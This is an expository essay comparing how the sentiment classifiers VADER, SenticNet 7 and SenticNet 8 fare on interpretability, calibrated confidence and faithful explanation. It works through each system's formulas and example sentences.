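# Interpretability, trustworthiness and explainability as separate properties of text classifiers

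## The three properties, shown on a word-list classifier

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing a label from a fixed set. Spam filters and programs that sort research papers by subject are text classifiers. Much of the research concerns sentiment analysis, which *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes as working out whether a writer feels positively or negatively about something. A text's polarity is whether it expresses a positive or a negative attitude. Many systems also allow a neutral label.

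There are two broad ways to build such a program. A knowledge-based system relies on a stored resource that people can read, such as a word list, a set of rules or a graph of concepts. A neural network instead passes the text through layers of arithmetic whose constants are called weights. Training adjusts the weights over many labelled examples until the network's labels mostly match the correct ones. Learning from examples has improved accuracy. *Sentiment Analysis on Movie Reviews* (Gosai, De and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracies on film-review benchmarks of about 82% for early classifiers that counted words and 97–98% for large language models. But nobody can look at one weight among millions and say what it contributes to a verdict of "negative". A word list is readable, but a fixed negative score for "dark" will be wrong when a review of a horror film uses the word as praise. Neurosymbolic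 systems combine neural networks with readable symbols, rules or graphs to try to be both accurate and readable.

One of these is SenticNet, a knowledge base of everyday concepts for sentiment analysis. Cambria, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *SenticNet 7*, list five properties of their system, three of which concern what a user can find out about an output:

- The system is interpretable because the process that turns input words and phrases into primitives is "fully transparent". A primitive is a basic concept, such as BUY or KILL, that stands for many words and phrases.
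- It is trustworthy because its outputs, positive or negative, "come with a confidence score".
- It is explainable because it ties those outputs explicitly to emotions and to "the input concepts that convey these".

(The remaining two are that the system needs no labelled training data and that its reasoning steps are reproducible.) *Sentic Computing*, on the SenticNet project's website, gives nearly the same three definitions for the framework as a whole and contrasts it with machine learning whose reasoning no one can inspect. Other researchers and standards bodies define the same terms differently.

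### From definitions to tests

Each of these definitions needs some adjustment before it can serve as a test for classifiers in general. Taken literally, two of them rule out any classifier without primitives or without a model of emotions, however open it is. The wording on confidence is too easy to satisfy, because a system can do so just by printing a number.

A classifier is interpretable if a person can follow the steps from any input to its output. SenticNet's wording covers only the steps from words to primitives, and a reader would also want to follow the rest. A worked example in a paper shows only that its authors could trace one sentence, which they chose. A stricter test is whether someone can take a new sentence, apply the system's rules by hand, and get the same output as the program.

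A classifier is trustworthy if its confidence scores are calibrated, meaning that they match how often it is right. A program that prints "90%" after every answer has a confidence score, but the score is worthless unless about 90% of its answers are correct. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard example: when a model assigns a probability of 80%, it should be correct 80% of the time. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) states the same condition for any confidence *p*, and adds that current language models tend to be overconfident, so substantially fewer than 90% of the labels they give with confidence above 0.9 may be right. Calibration isn't the same as accuracy, since a classifier that is right only 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated if it reports 60% each time.

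Assessing explainability means asking whether the output comes with reasons and whether those reasons produced it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the process behind the output, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can have either property without the other. They give the example of a separate text generator that learns from human-written explanations and then writes one for each of a classifier's decisions. Its explanations will sound right because it learned to write ones that do, but nothing ties them to the classifier's computation. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in a courtroom, where a judge reads it alongside a prediction of reoffending and mistakes the explanation for the model's reasoning.

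By Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, asking people whether an explanation looks good doesn't test its faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. Researchers can instead delete the words that the explanation marks as important and see whether the output changes, though even this test is indirect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, since the available checks rest on different assumptions and can give different results. Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to ask how faithful an explanation is for a given task or kind of input, rather than treat faithfulness as all or nothing.

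The generator's sentences are a post hoc explanation, one that a separate method computes after the output without changing the classifier. The widely used tools LIME and SHAP, which estimate how much each word mattered, also produce post hoc explanations, and *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) likewise warns that these can be convincing without being accurate. The alternative is a classifier simple enough to be its own explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that its proponents have to support with the same checks.

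### VADER's list and rules

VADER is a good first case because it is small enough to check completely. Hutto and Gilbert built it for social media posts (*VADER*, 2014), and it is still the standard low-compute baseline. For example, *LLM-Based vs. Lexicon-Based Sentiment Signals for Tail-Risk Detection in Meme Stocks* (2026) compares language models with it on Reddit posts about shares.

The classifier is built around a list of just over 7,500 words, emoticons, acronyms and slang terms, each with a score. To make the list, Hutto and Gilbert gathered over 9,000 candidates and paid ten people to rate each one from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive). They kept a candidate if its average rating was not zero and the raters did not disagree too widely. "Okay" has a score of 0.9, "good" 1.9, "great" 3.1, "horrible" −2.5 and the frowning face ":(" −2.2.

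Five rules then adjust these scores. Hutto and Gilbert found them by having two experts go through 800 tweets and note what made the feeling seem stronger or weaker. Exclamation marks strengthen a score, and so do capitals when the rest of the text is in ordinary type. Words like "extremely" also strengthen a score, while words like "marginally" weaken it. The word "but" halves the scores before it and makes those after it 50% stronger. The program also checks the three words before each listed word for a negation, which by their estimate catches nearly 90% of the cases where a negation flips the polarity.

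The sizes of several adjustments come from an experiment in which thirty raters scored versions of the same tweets with and without each feature. The program uses the average differences, which are 0.733 for capitals and 0.293 for an intensifying word. *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, by Hutto, Klein and colleagues, is part of NLTK, a free Python library for language processing. It multiplies a negated word's score by −0.74, which reverses the sign and makes the score about a quarter smaller.

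The program adds up the adjusted scores and squeezes the sum *s* into the range from −1 to 1:

score = s / √(s² + 15)

The constant 15 sets how quickly the score flattens out as the sum *s* grows. The score is roughly *s* divided by 3.9 when the sum is small, and it approaches 1 but never reaches it as the sum gets larger. A sum of 10 gives 0.93.

That is nearly the whole system. For "The book was good." only one word is on the list, so *s* is 1.9, its square is 3.61, the square root of 18.61 is 4.314, and 1.9 divided by 4.314 is 0.4404. NLTK's *Sample usage for sentiment* has exactly that figure, as does vaderSentiment's *Python Code Example*, the documentation for the standalone version. "Not good" gives 1.9 × −0.74 = −1.406, and so a score of about −0.34. NLTK's sample sentence uses "never", which has the same factor. More of the published scores come out the same way:

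| Sentence | Sum before squeezing | Published score |
|---|---|---|
| The book was good. | 1.9 | 0.4404 |
| The book was kind of good. | 1.9 − 0.293 = 1.607 | 0.3832 |
| Sentiment analysis has never been good. | 1.9 × −0.74 = −1.406 | −0.3412 |
| At least it isn't a horrible book. | −2.5 × −0.74 = 1.85 | 0.4310 |
| Today SUX! | −1.5 − 0.733 − 0.292 = −2.525 | −0.5461 |

(The 0.292 in the last row is for the exclamation mark.)

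### Can a person follow it?

A person with a pocket calculator can work out the classifier's output from the word list, and can also recover an entry in the list from the output. One of NLTK's longer samples calls a plot "good" and then, after "but", complains of "uncompelling" characters and dialogue that is "not great". Its published score is −0.7042, which corresponds to a sum of −3.841. "Good" comes before the "but" and keeps half its value, 0.95. "Not great" comes after it, so it contributes 3.1 × −0.74 × 1.5 = −3.441. Subtracting both from the sum leaves −1.35 for "uncompelling", which also follows the "but", so dividing by 1.5 gives its list score of −0.9. The list has about 7,500 entries, too many to memorise, but only a handful affect the score of a given sentence.

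Hutto and Gilbert say the list and rules are more interpretable to people outside computer science because they are directly accessible and easy to inspect and modify. The claim holds for readers who have the code. The paper's five rules leave out the negation factor and several special cases, so a reader who has only the paper will mispredict the classifier's output for some sentences.

To follow the last step, from score to label, a reader also has to know which thresholds were used. Hutto and Gilbert label a text positive at +0.05 or above and negative at −0.05 or below. vaderSentiment's *About the Scoring* gives the typical thresholds as ±0.5, perhaps because of a misplaced decimal point. "The book was good." scores 0.4404, so it is positive by the paper's thresholds and neutral by the documentation's.

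Being able to read a system also makes it possible to find its mistakes. One branch of the NLTK code is evidently meant for praise such as "has never been this good", where "never" is not really a negation. The branch multiplies the word's score by 1.25 and skips the usual reversal for negation. But because of the way its conditions combine, it can also apply to a sentence without "never" if "so" or "this" comes directly before the listed word. In "The food was not really so good", the intensifiers raise the score of "good" to about 2.47, and the branch raises it to 3.09. The "not" three words back has no effect, so the sentence gets a score of about +0.62. That is plainly wrong, and anyone who reads the code can find the line that causes the error, which would not be possible with a neural network that misread the same sentence.

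### Does it give its reasons?

VADER outputs four numbers and, by default, doesn't report which words it used. But it computes a score for each word along the way, and a programmer can easily display that list, so no post hoc method has to estimate the reasons for the output.

The word scores are also the actual quantities the program adds up, so an explanation that gives "good, 1.9" for the sentence about the book is complete. Jacovi and Goldberg's demand for evidence is easy to meet here, because removing "good" reduces the sum to zero, as the explanation implies. When a rule applies, the explanation has to include it. For example, highlighting "good" in "has never been good" would be misleading without the −0.74.

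A faithful explanation can still give poor reasons for a score. NLTK's samples include "the twin towers collapsed today", which scores −0.2732. That score implies that only one word in the sentence is on VADER's list, with a rating of −1.1, and the word is almost certainly "collapsed". "Today sux" scores −0.3612, so VADER rates a minor grumble as more negative than a catastrophe. The word ratings accurately explain both scores, but they won't persuade anyone that the ranking is right. "But then it breaks", surely a complaint about a product, scores zero because none of its words are on the list.

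*AIPsy-Affect* (2026) documents the same thing on a larger scale. Its 480 test passages include stories that convey an emotion without naming it, and neutral passages for comparison. VADER reacted to the neutral passages with vivid technical vocabulary because its list includes words such as "error" and "block", which expressed no feeling there. In the emotional stories it matched "death", "died" and "withdrawal", which describe events and don't name emotions. A user shown these words would know exactly why VADER gave its result, and would have good reason to ignore that result.

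VADER meets only half of the criterion as SenticNet words it. It links its output to words in the input but has no model of emotions, so it cannot distinguish between fear, anger and sadness when it gives a negative score. It does meet the broader test, which requires that the output have reasons and that those reasons be the true ones.

### What does 0.44 measure?

VADER's compound score measures strength of feeling. The documentation calls it a "normalized, weighted composite score", and a comment in the code describes it as a number for sentiment strength. Decent evidence supports this. On about 4,200 tweets, Hutto and Gilbert found a correlation of 0.881 between VADER's scores and the average intensity rating from 20 people. Individual raters' correlation with that average was only slightly higher, at 0.888.

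The score of 0.44 is not the probability that the label is right. If it were, the label "positive" for "The book was good." would be more likely wrong than right, which is absurd. A higher score doesn't necessarily mean a safer answer either. Gosai and colleagues give "Great, another 3-hour snooze-fest" as an example of sarcasm. If "great" is the only listed word in it, VADER scores the line at about 0.62, the same as the mishandled sentence about the food. Both of those labels are wrong, yet both sentences score higher than the correctly labeled book sentence. A few hand-picked sentences can't establish how often this happens, but they do show that nothing in the formula prevents it. The formula uses only word scores and punctuation, with no information about past errors.

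Neutral texts also show that the size of a VADER score doesn't measure confidence. Under the paper's thresholds, a text is neutral when its score lies between −0.05 and +0.05. If the size of the score were confidence, no neutral label could have a confidence above 5%.

The other three numbers in the output are easier to mistake for probabilities, because the positive, neutral and negative figures for each text add up to 1. The documentation describes them as proportions of the text. "The book was good." has a positive figure of 0.492 and "The movie was too good" has one of 0.42, although both have the same overall score of 0.4404. The second figure is lower because the sentence has one more unlisted word. *Experimenting with UD Adaptation of an Unsupervised Rule-based Approach for Sentiment Analysis* (2023) nonetheless describes VADER's outputs, including the overall score, as "a probability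 measure between 0 and 1", although the overall score can be as low as −1. *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (2025) uses VADER to score language models' arguments about public transport, partly to gauge the degree of conviction in them. Conviction in the text is at least related to strength of feeling, but it has no bearing on how often VADER labels texts correctly.

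Unlike the word-list classifier, a naive Bayes classifier outputs a probability. It learns from labelled texts how often each word occurs under each label. Jurafsky and Martin train one on five tiny film reviews, three negative and two positive, and give it the phrase "predictable with no fun". For each label, it multiplies the label's share of the training reviews by the frequencies of the words under that label. The results are about 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ for negative and 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ for positive. Dividing the first by the total gives a 65% probability that the phrase is negative. This number at least estimates how likely the label is to be correct. There is no reason to expect it to be calibrated, since there are only five training reviews and the formula treats words as independent of one another. But one could check by collecting the phrases that get 65% and counting how many are negative.

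VADER provides no confidence score to check. Hutto and Gilbert report an F1 score, a measure of accuracy that penalises both missed and mistaken labels, of 0.96 on tweets, against 0.84 for individual human raters. But that figure describes the system as a whole and is the same for a plain compliment and a sarcastic one, so it can't help a user decide which label to double-check. Somebody with a few thousand labelled texts could group them by VADER's score, calculate the percentage of correct labels in each group, and show that percentage next to new outputs with similar scores. This would give users a real confidence score, at least for texts of the same sort, without making the word list or the rules any harder to read.

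## SenticNet 7: a knowledge graph that claims all three properties

VADER gives faithful reasons for its labels, but it has no confidence score and can't tell anger from sadness. The makers of SenticNet 7 say it provides a confidence score, emotions and reasoning that anyone can follow. It is also far bigger than VADER. sentibank's *SenticNet*, a documentation page for a Python collection of sentiment dictionaries, reports that it grew from about 6,000 concepts in 2010 to 300,000 in 2022. A concept can be a single word or a phrase such as "accomplish goal".

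The concepts form a graph in which words and phrases link to primitives, primitives link to simpler primitives, and the simplest primitives link to emotions. To classify a sentence, the program finds the concepts in it, looks up their polarity and combines the results using grammatical rules. A neural network helped build the graph.

### Building the graph

In the 1970s researchers tried to write this sort of resource by hand. Cambria and colleagues say the time and effort of writing enough rules was one of the main reasons the field gave up. They automate much of the work with XLNet, a large language model trained to predict the words of a text in random order.

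Their raw material is ConceptNet, a network of common-sense knowledge written by volunteers. They extract pairs such as a verb and its noun, each with a sample sentence, and then look for words that could replace one member of the pair. Suppose the sentence is "She accepted the offer" and the word to replace is "accepted". XLNet turns the word into a vector *p* (a long list of numbers) and the rest of the sentence into another vector *c*. Each candidate word *w* then gets a score:

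score = cos(*w*, *p*) × cos(*w*, *c*) × cos(XLNet(*c*, *w*), XLNet(*c*, *p*))

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The first factor measures how close the candidate is to the original word, and the second measures how well it fits the rest of the sentence. The third compares the sentence with the candidate in place to the original sentence. With made-up values of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, a candidate scores 0.504. A candidate that is just as close to the original word but fits the sentence badly might have values of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.5, and would score 0.12. The best candidates form a group of near-synonyms. For the primitive ACCEPT, the group includes "welcome", "agree" and "embrace".

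This method has an obvious weakness for sentiment analysis, because "She rejected the offer" is just as natural a sentence. Words with opposite feelings often appear in the same places, so a second stage separates them by emotion. It uses the links between ConceptNet's concepts and 24 emotion nodes. Cambria and colleagues take six standard measures of how closely two items in a graph are related, such as how many neighbours they share, and add them up:

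S(*x*, *y*) = Σ φₖ × (sₖ(*x*, *y*) − min sₖ) / (max sₖ − min sₖ)

The fraction rescales each measure sₖ to run from 0 to 1, and φₖ is that measure's weight in the total. SenticNet 7 chooses the weights using quantum-behaved particle swarm optimisation, which despite its name runs on an ordinary computer. The method starts from many random guesses, then moves each one towards its own best weights so far and the best weights from any guess, using random numbers to set the size of the steps. It keeps the weights that best predict which concepts belong together.

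Cambria and colleagues then name each group after its most representative word and pair it with its opposite, such as ACCEPT with REJECT. With these groups, they don't have to score millions of phrases one at a time. "Help buddy", "assist pal" and "stand up for homeboy" all become SUPPORT(FRIEND), which is positive. With ten verbs for supporting and ten nouns for friends, that one entry would cover a hundred phrases.

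### From "murdered" to "negative"

The main worked example in the paper is the sentence "Roberta murdered Elmo". The graph defines each primitive in terms of the one below it:

| Level | Primitive | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | MURDER | KILL(PERSON) |
| 2 | KILL | DEACTIVATE(LIFE) |
| 1 | DEACTIVATE | TERMINATE(PROCESS) |
| 0 | TERMINATE(*x*) | *x* goes from existing to not existing |

TERMINATE is a superprimitive, meaning it is defined in logic, without simpler primitives. Replacing each primitive with its definition turns the sentence into "Roberta TERMINATE(Elmo.LIFE.PROCESS)", roughly "Roberta ended the process of Elmo's life". The graph links such an ending to fear and anger towards the person who caused it, and to sadness for the one who suffered it. All three emotions are negative, so the sentence is negative.

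SenticNet's website breaks down the phrase "shop for iPhone" in the same way. The phrase becomes BUY(PHONE), and BUY(*x*) means GET(*x*) and GIVE($). GET(*x*) is the change from not having *x* to having it, which leads to the superprimitive HAVE. The example doesn't go on to assign an emotion or a polarity.

For speed, the program stores the result at the top of the chain (MURDER is negative) instead of working through every step each time, and it can show the steps when somebody asks for them. Although the user sees the steps only after the output, the stored label came from those same steps, so they aren't an outside method's estimate of what happened. The explanation would become unfaithful if someone edited a definition and forgot to update the stored label.

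The example is incomplete, though, because Cambria and colleagues attach fear, anger and sadness to TERMINATE(*x*) without saying what *x* has to be. Taken literally, this would make ending a war or a headache sad. They do say the system infers polarity by combining verb primitives with noun primitives, which presumably handles such cases. But no step in the murder chain depends on whether the thing that ended was good or bad, so a reader also needs the rule for combining primitives to predict the label for "the treaty ended the war".

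### The Hourglass of Emotions

The step from emotions to polarity relies on the Hourglass of Emotions model. *The Hourglass Model Revisited* (Susanto, Livingstone and colleagues, 2020) arranges emotions along four dimensions: Introspection (joy to sadness), Temper (calmness to anger), Attitude (pleasantness to disgust) and Sensitivity (eagerness to fear). Each dimension has six levels, which gives the 24 emotions. The levels of Introspection, for example, are ecstasy, joy, contentment, melancholy, sadness and grief.

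A concept *c* has a value on each dimension, positive or negative, or zero if the dimension plays no part. Its polarity is

p = (I + T + A + S) / (|sgn I| + |sgn T| + |sgn A| + |sgn S|)

where I, T, A and S are the four values. Each term below the line is 1 if that dimension is active and 0 if it isn't, so the formula is just the average of the active dimensions. With made-up values of −0.8 for anger and −0.6 for fear, the polarity is −1.4 / 2 = −0.7.

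An earlier version of the model always divided a concept's intensity by 3. Susanto and colleagues give the example of "death", which is linked only to grief. If grief had a value of −0.9, "death" would have got −0.3. A concept linked to both anger and fear at the same strength would have got −0.6, just because it involved two emotions. The new formula gives −0.9 in both cases.

Because the polarity score is an average, opposing emotions can also cancel out. Susanto and colleagues describe submission as fear combined with pleasantness. If the two are equally strong, the score is zero, the same as for a concept that evokes no emotion. Someone who also sees the two emotions can tell these cases apart, so here the emotional part of the explanation adds information.

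Susanto and colleagues designed the emotion model to detect polarity and don't present it as a definitive account of human emotions. They left out surprise because it is neither positive nor negative by itself, and a neutral emotion would lead to wrong labels. The model therefore has no emotion for a reader who was simply surprised by a plot twist.

The evaluation compared the new model with the old Hourglass and several well-known alternatives on three collections of reviews, the largest with over 110,000 sentences about mobile phones. The new model gave the most accurate polarity labels. Most of its mistakes involved sarcasm or phrases that failed to trigger the right grammatical rule. However, the test scored only whether each sentence was correctly labelled positive or negative. If the program linked a disgusted review to fear, the label was still negative and counted as correct. The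 results are good evidence that the emotions help with polarity, but they don't show whether the program identified the emotions the writer expressed.

This doesn't make the explanation unfaithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. The program uses the emotions to determine the polarity, so if it wrongly used fear, an explanation that mentions fear accurately describes the error. SenticNet 7 has a good claim to explainability, and a better one than VADER, because it reports both the concept and the emotion that connects it to the label. But "fear" here is a step in the calculation, and doesn't necessarily mean that the writer was afraid.

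### Which steps can a person follow?

Sentences usually contain more than one concept, so the program combines them using rules called sentic patterns. Susanto and colleagues compare these rules to an electronic circuit in which the concepts with a polarity are the sources of current. "Very" works as an amplifier, "rather" as a resistor and "not" as a switch that reverses the value.

*Quality of Sentiment Analysis Tools* (Mammar Kouadri, Ouziri and colleagues, 2021) traces the sentence "China does not want to supplant the US, but it will keep growing" through SenticNet 5, a 2018 version. The program finds the concepts "china", which is neutral, and "supplant_US" and "keep_grow", which are both positive. "Not" turns "supplant_US" negative. The rule for "but" then gives the whole sentence the polarity of the part after "but", which is positive. SenticNet's rule ignores the part before "but",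 while VADER's only reduces its weight.

Anyone with the list of concepts and the rules can repeat those steps. The first step, splitting the text into concepts, is probably the hardest to reproduce by hand, because it depends on software that analyses the grammar.

It is much harder to say why "supplant_US" is positive in the first place. The even older SenticNet 2.0 has the same problem. For the sentence "Boring, it's Monday morning", *Comparing and Combining Sentiment Analysis Methods* (2014) gives its scores as −0.383 for "boring" and +0.228 for "Monday morning". Their average of −0.077 is easy to check, but the calculation doesn't explain why "Monday morning" has a positive score.

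In VADER, a word has its score because ten people rated it. SenticNet 7 assigns a word to a primitive using the product of three cosines, all calculated from vectors whose individual numbers a reader can't interpret. Somebody with the code and the model could reproduce that product but would still have no reason for it.

Cambria and colleagues' claim that the step from words to primitives is "fully transparent" is true only of applying the graph, when the program looks up which primitive a word belongs to. A neural network assigned the words to primitives in the first place, and that assignment is no more transparent than any other use of a neural network.

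SenticNet's website criticises machine learning because "different training or tweaking leads to different results". The random search for weights can have the same problem, since two runs that start from different guesses may produce different weights and so group some concepts differently. The makers have put code online, and anyone who uses the same finished graph gets the same entries. But a graph rebuilt from scratch may differ from the original unless the random numbers are also on record.

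Suppose a fan writes, "She murdered that guitar solo and the crowd went wild", as praise. If the program takes "murdered" to be MURDER, it will infer that she ended the solo's existence, and it will attach fear and anger to her and sadness to the solo. A user can read every step, including the first, which is wrong. A stricter program might detect that MURDER requires a person, which a solo isn't. The graph might also contain a separate entry for the slang use, and a user can check whether it does. But if the entry is missing, the graph doesn't record why the network failed to produce it.

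Still, a user who finds the bad entry can correct it and know which other phrases the change will affect. That is an advantage over a fully neural classifier, even if the user never learns where the mistake came from.

### The confidence score and sentic paths

Cambria and colleagues say that each result has a confidence score between 0 and 100%, calculated "by means of sentic paths". The formula is not in the paper's introduction, the website's description of the framework, or the website's copy of the paper, which skips from page 3833 to page 3837 and so omits the section on sentic paths. Someone with only these documents cannot work out why one output got 85% and another 60%.

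The technique behind it is easier to describe. A principal path is a smooth route between two points in a cloud of data that stays close to where the data are, much as a road between two cities might bend to pass through the towns on the way. To find it, an algorithm places a chain of waypoints between the two fixed ends and makes this total as small as possible:

cost = Σ (distance from each data point to its nearest waypoint)² + *s* × Σ (distance between neighbouring waypoints)²

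The first sum pulls the waypoints towards the data, and the second keeps the chain short and even. A very large *s* makes the path almost straight, while a very small *s* makes it zigzag from one cluster to the next. The algorithm tries a range of values and picks a compromise.

In SenticNet 7, the two ends of the path are opposite primitives, such as ACCEPT and REJECT, and Cambria and colleagues use the path to refine the groups. The confidence score may well depend on where a concept lies along this path, with high scores near the ends and low ones around the middle. That is a guess, but the design would be sensible because a concept halfway between acceptance and rejection is hard to classify.

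If the guess is right, a score of 90% means that the concept is close to one end of a path. A high score could easily correlate with a correct label, but nothing in the method makes labels with a 90% score correct nine times out of ten. The score would also depend only on the concept, not on the sentence. "Murdered" is near the negative end whether it appears in a crime report or in praise for a guitarist, so the program would give both a high score and mislabel the praise as negative.

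Earlier work on principal paths doesn't fill this gap. *Cognitive Insights into Sentic Spaces Using Principal Paths* (Ragusa, Gastaldo and colleagues, 2019) used them to study whether the layout of AffectiveSpace, a map that places concepts with similar emotions close together, agreed with the Hourglass model. The method produces a graph as a "qualitative measure". The graph can help someone judge whether the concepts are in sensible places, but it doesn't measure how often a label is right.

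The abstract and introduction of the SenticNet 7 paper don't mention any test of whether the confidence scores are calibrated, and neither does the website's description. sentibank's summary of the experiments gives only accuracy. The dictionaries that sentibank distributes omit the confidence scores but include each concept's polarity, related concepts, values on the emotional dimensions and emotion labels. The polarity runs from −1 to 1 and measures intensity, so using it as a confidence score would repeat the mistake that people make with VADER's compound score.

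SenticNet 7 therefore meets its makers' definition of trustworthy, which requires only a score. There is no public evidence that it meets the stricter definition. Testing this would take little work, because the makers already had labelled datasets from their accuracy tests. Even the average score on each dataset would be informative. A calibrated classifier's average confidence equals its accuracy, so on a dataset where it gets 77% of the labels right, its scores should average about 77%.

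### Accuracy and paraphrases

That 77% is close to SenticNet 7's worst result. According to sentibank, SenticNet 7's makers compared it with 20 popular sentiment dictionaries on ten datasets, and it was the most accurate, scoring from 77.04% to 90.08%. The test left out neutral texts, so the program only had to choose between positive and negative. Comparing a dictionary with other dictionaries is fair, but they were fairly easy to beat in 2022. The large language models in Gosai and colleagues' figures score higher, though on different tests.

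Independent tests have been less favourable, though all of them concern older versions. A 2016 benchmark ran 24 methods on 18 labelled datasets, and an early SenticNet wasn't among the best overall, even when methods only had to choose between positive and negative. On short reviews, though, it was one of the top four. The benchmark also found that methods often do better on the datasets their makers used to evaluate them, so there is reason to be a little careful with the figures for SenticNet 7 until someone else repeats the test.

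Mammar Kouadri and colleagues tested something that matters more for a system built on primitives. They ran six tools on five datasets to see whether texts with the same meaning got the same label. Primitives ought to help here, since their whole purpose is to bring different wordings together under one concept. The study used SenticNet 5, which already had primitives and about 100,000 concepts. Three of the tweets in its opening example are about the same piece of news:

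| Tweet | People | SenticNet 5 | VADER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump softens stance on China technology crackdown | Positive | Positive | Neutral |
| Trump drops new restrictions on China investment | Positive | Negative | Neutral |
| Donald Trump softens tone on Chinese investments | Positive | Positive | Neutral |

People gave all three the same label, but SenticNet 5 didn't. It's debatable whether the three mean the same thing, since dropping a restriction goes further than softening one's tone. The full example has eight tweets, and SenticNet 5 agreed with people on four of them. Three of its four errors were in a group about China's objections to American measures against Huawei, where it labelled every tweet positive and people labelled every one negative. VADER was consistent, labelling all eight tweets neutral, but it never matched people's labels.

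The researchers picked the eight tweets to illustrate a problem, so the tweets can't be used to estimate an error rate. But across the full study, they found inconsistent labels in tools of every type, whether based on word lists, rules or machine learning. SenticNet 7 has about three times as many concepts as the version they tested and uses a different method to find primitives, so it may well do better.

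Paraphrases could also be used to test SenticNet 7's confidence score without labeled texts. When a program labels one text positive and its paraphrase negative, and the true label for both is one or the other, exactly one of the two answers is correct. The program's accuracy over many such pairs is therefore 50%, and its average confidence on them should also be 50%. If SenticNet 7's average were 85%, its scores would be far too high on those texts.

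## SenticNet 8: adding a neural network to the knowledge base

SenticNet 7 looks words up in a finished graph, whatever the context. *SenticNet 8* (Cambria, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) enlarges the knowledge base to 400,000 concepts and adds a neural network that uses the rest of the sentence to pick a suitable primitive. The network also works out the final label, which SenticNet 7 leaves to grammatical rules.

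They define the three properties in almost the same words as before and say that SenticNet 8 has them, "unlike all baselines used in this work". The baselines, or comparison systems, are ChatGPT, RoBERTa (a smaller language model), and two simpler classifiers.

The full design has three stages. The first reduces "bought" to "buy" and "purchasing" to "purchase". The second replaces both with the primitive BUY(*x*). The third describes BUY(*x*) as a change in who owns what. The published algorithm covers the second stage and the labelling.

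### From a sentence to a label

The algorithm labels a sentence in five steps:

1. An encoder, which is a neural network with earlier training on a large amount of text, turns each word into a vector that also reflects the words around it.
2. An attention module gives each word an attention weight, which sets how much the word contributes to a combined vector for the sentence. The program keeps the few words with the largest weights.
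3. For each of these, the program finds the primitives in SenticNet 7 that could replace it and calculates how far their vectors are from the word's own, on average. A large average suggests that the word has several very different meanings. The program keeps the words with the largest averages.
4. A second network, the substitution module, picks the primitive whose vector is closest to the word's vector in that sentence.
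5. The program puts the primitives into the sentence, runs the new version through the encoder and the attention module, and calculates a probability for each label.

The paper doesn't say how many words the program keeps at each step. In an earlier paper from the same group, *Neurosymbolic Sentiment Analysis with Dynamic Word Sense Disambiguation*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2023) used a nearly identical algorithm, with synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet where SenticNet 8 uses primitives. They kept five words by attention weight and replaced two of them, so most of a typical sentence stayed unchanged.

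The probabilities in the last step come from softmax, a formula that turns any list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

probability of label *i* = exp(*zᵢ*) / Σ exp(*zⱼ*)

Here *zᵢ* is the network's score for label *i*, and exp(*z*) is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *z*. Suppose the scores are 2 for positive and 0 for negative. Their exponentials are 7.39 and 1, so the probability of "positive" is 7.39 / 8.39, or 88%.

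Softmax doesn't ensure that this probability is a calibrated measure of confidence. Doubling both scores would leave the label unchanged but raise the probability from 88% to 98%. Training discourages overconfidence to some extent, because the penalty for each example is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. The penalty for a wrong answer is 2.1 at 88% and 4.0 at 98%. But these penalties apply to the training texts, and the network may be much less accurate on new ones.

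### What the reward favours

The substitution module first learns to tell an appropriate primitive from other primitives associated with the same word. It then trains together with the polarity classifier. For each word it is going to replace, the program tries several candidates in turn and records the probability *P* that the classifier gives to the correct label. Each candidate gets a weight:

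θ = β × *P*²

The constant β balances this part of the training against the rest, and Zhang and colleagues set it to 0.0001. The program trains the module as if each candidate were the right answer, and θ sets the weight given to each candidate.

For example, the correct label for the review "The hotel was cheap but the noise kept us awake" is negative. If the candidates for "cheap" are INEXPENSIVE and SHODDY, and the classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.6 with the first and 0.9 with the second, the weights are 0.36β and 0.81β. SHODDY then counts 2.25 times as much, even though the writer was talking about the price. Because the reward depends only on the label, a primitive that helps predict the label can get more weight even if it distorts the meaning.

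The damage is limited because the module can choose only from primitives that SenticNet already associates with the word, it has been trained on meaning, and β is small. Still, in the version Zhang and colleagues tested, substitutions helped only when the reward let the module learn from the labels. Average accuracy on three datasets was 92.17% without substitutions, 91.78% with substitutions chosen by meaning alone, and 93.08% with substitutions and the reward. The module may have learned from the reward how words are used in tweets or financial news, which would be a good reason for the gain, but nobody checked how often the replacements kept the original meaning.

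Some of the substitutions in their examples changed the meaning. In a tweet that began "Is just at work for the day" and ended with a headache, the program replaced "just" with "good" because the software that identifies parts of speech had taken "just" for an adjective. The label went from negative to positive. In another sentence, a film's "delicious and delicately funny look" at a neighbourhood became a "delighted" one. The label was correct with either word, and Zhang and colleagues count this as a success, but the new word describes whoever is looking instead of a look that the audience enjoys.

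### What a person can read

| Step | What a person can read | What stays opaque |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | Nothing useful | What the numbers in the vectors mean |
| Choosing words | The attention weight of each word | Why the weights have those values |
| Replacing words | The old word and its primitive | Why that primitive's vector was closest |
| Labelling | The rewritten sentence and the probabilities | The arithmetic that connects them |

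The third row is an advantage over an ordinary neural classifier, because anyone who saw "just" turn into "good" would know at once what had gone wrong. The network then classifies the new sentence, so the replacement is part of the computation rather than an explanation produced afterwards. The attention weights are harder to judge, since researchers disagree about whether such weights explain an output.

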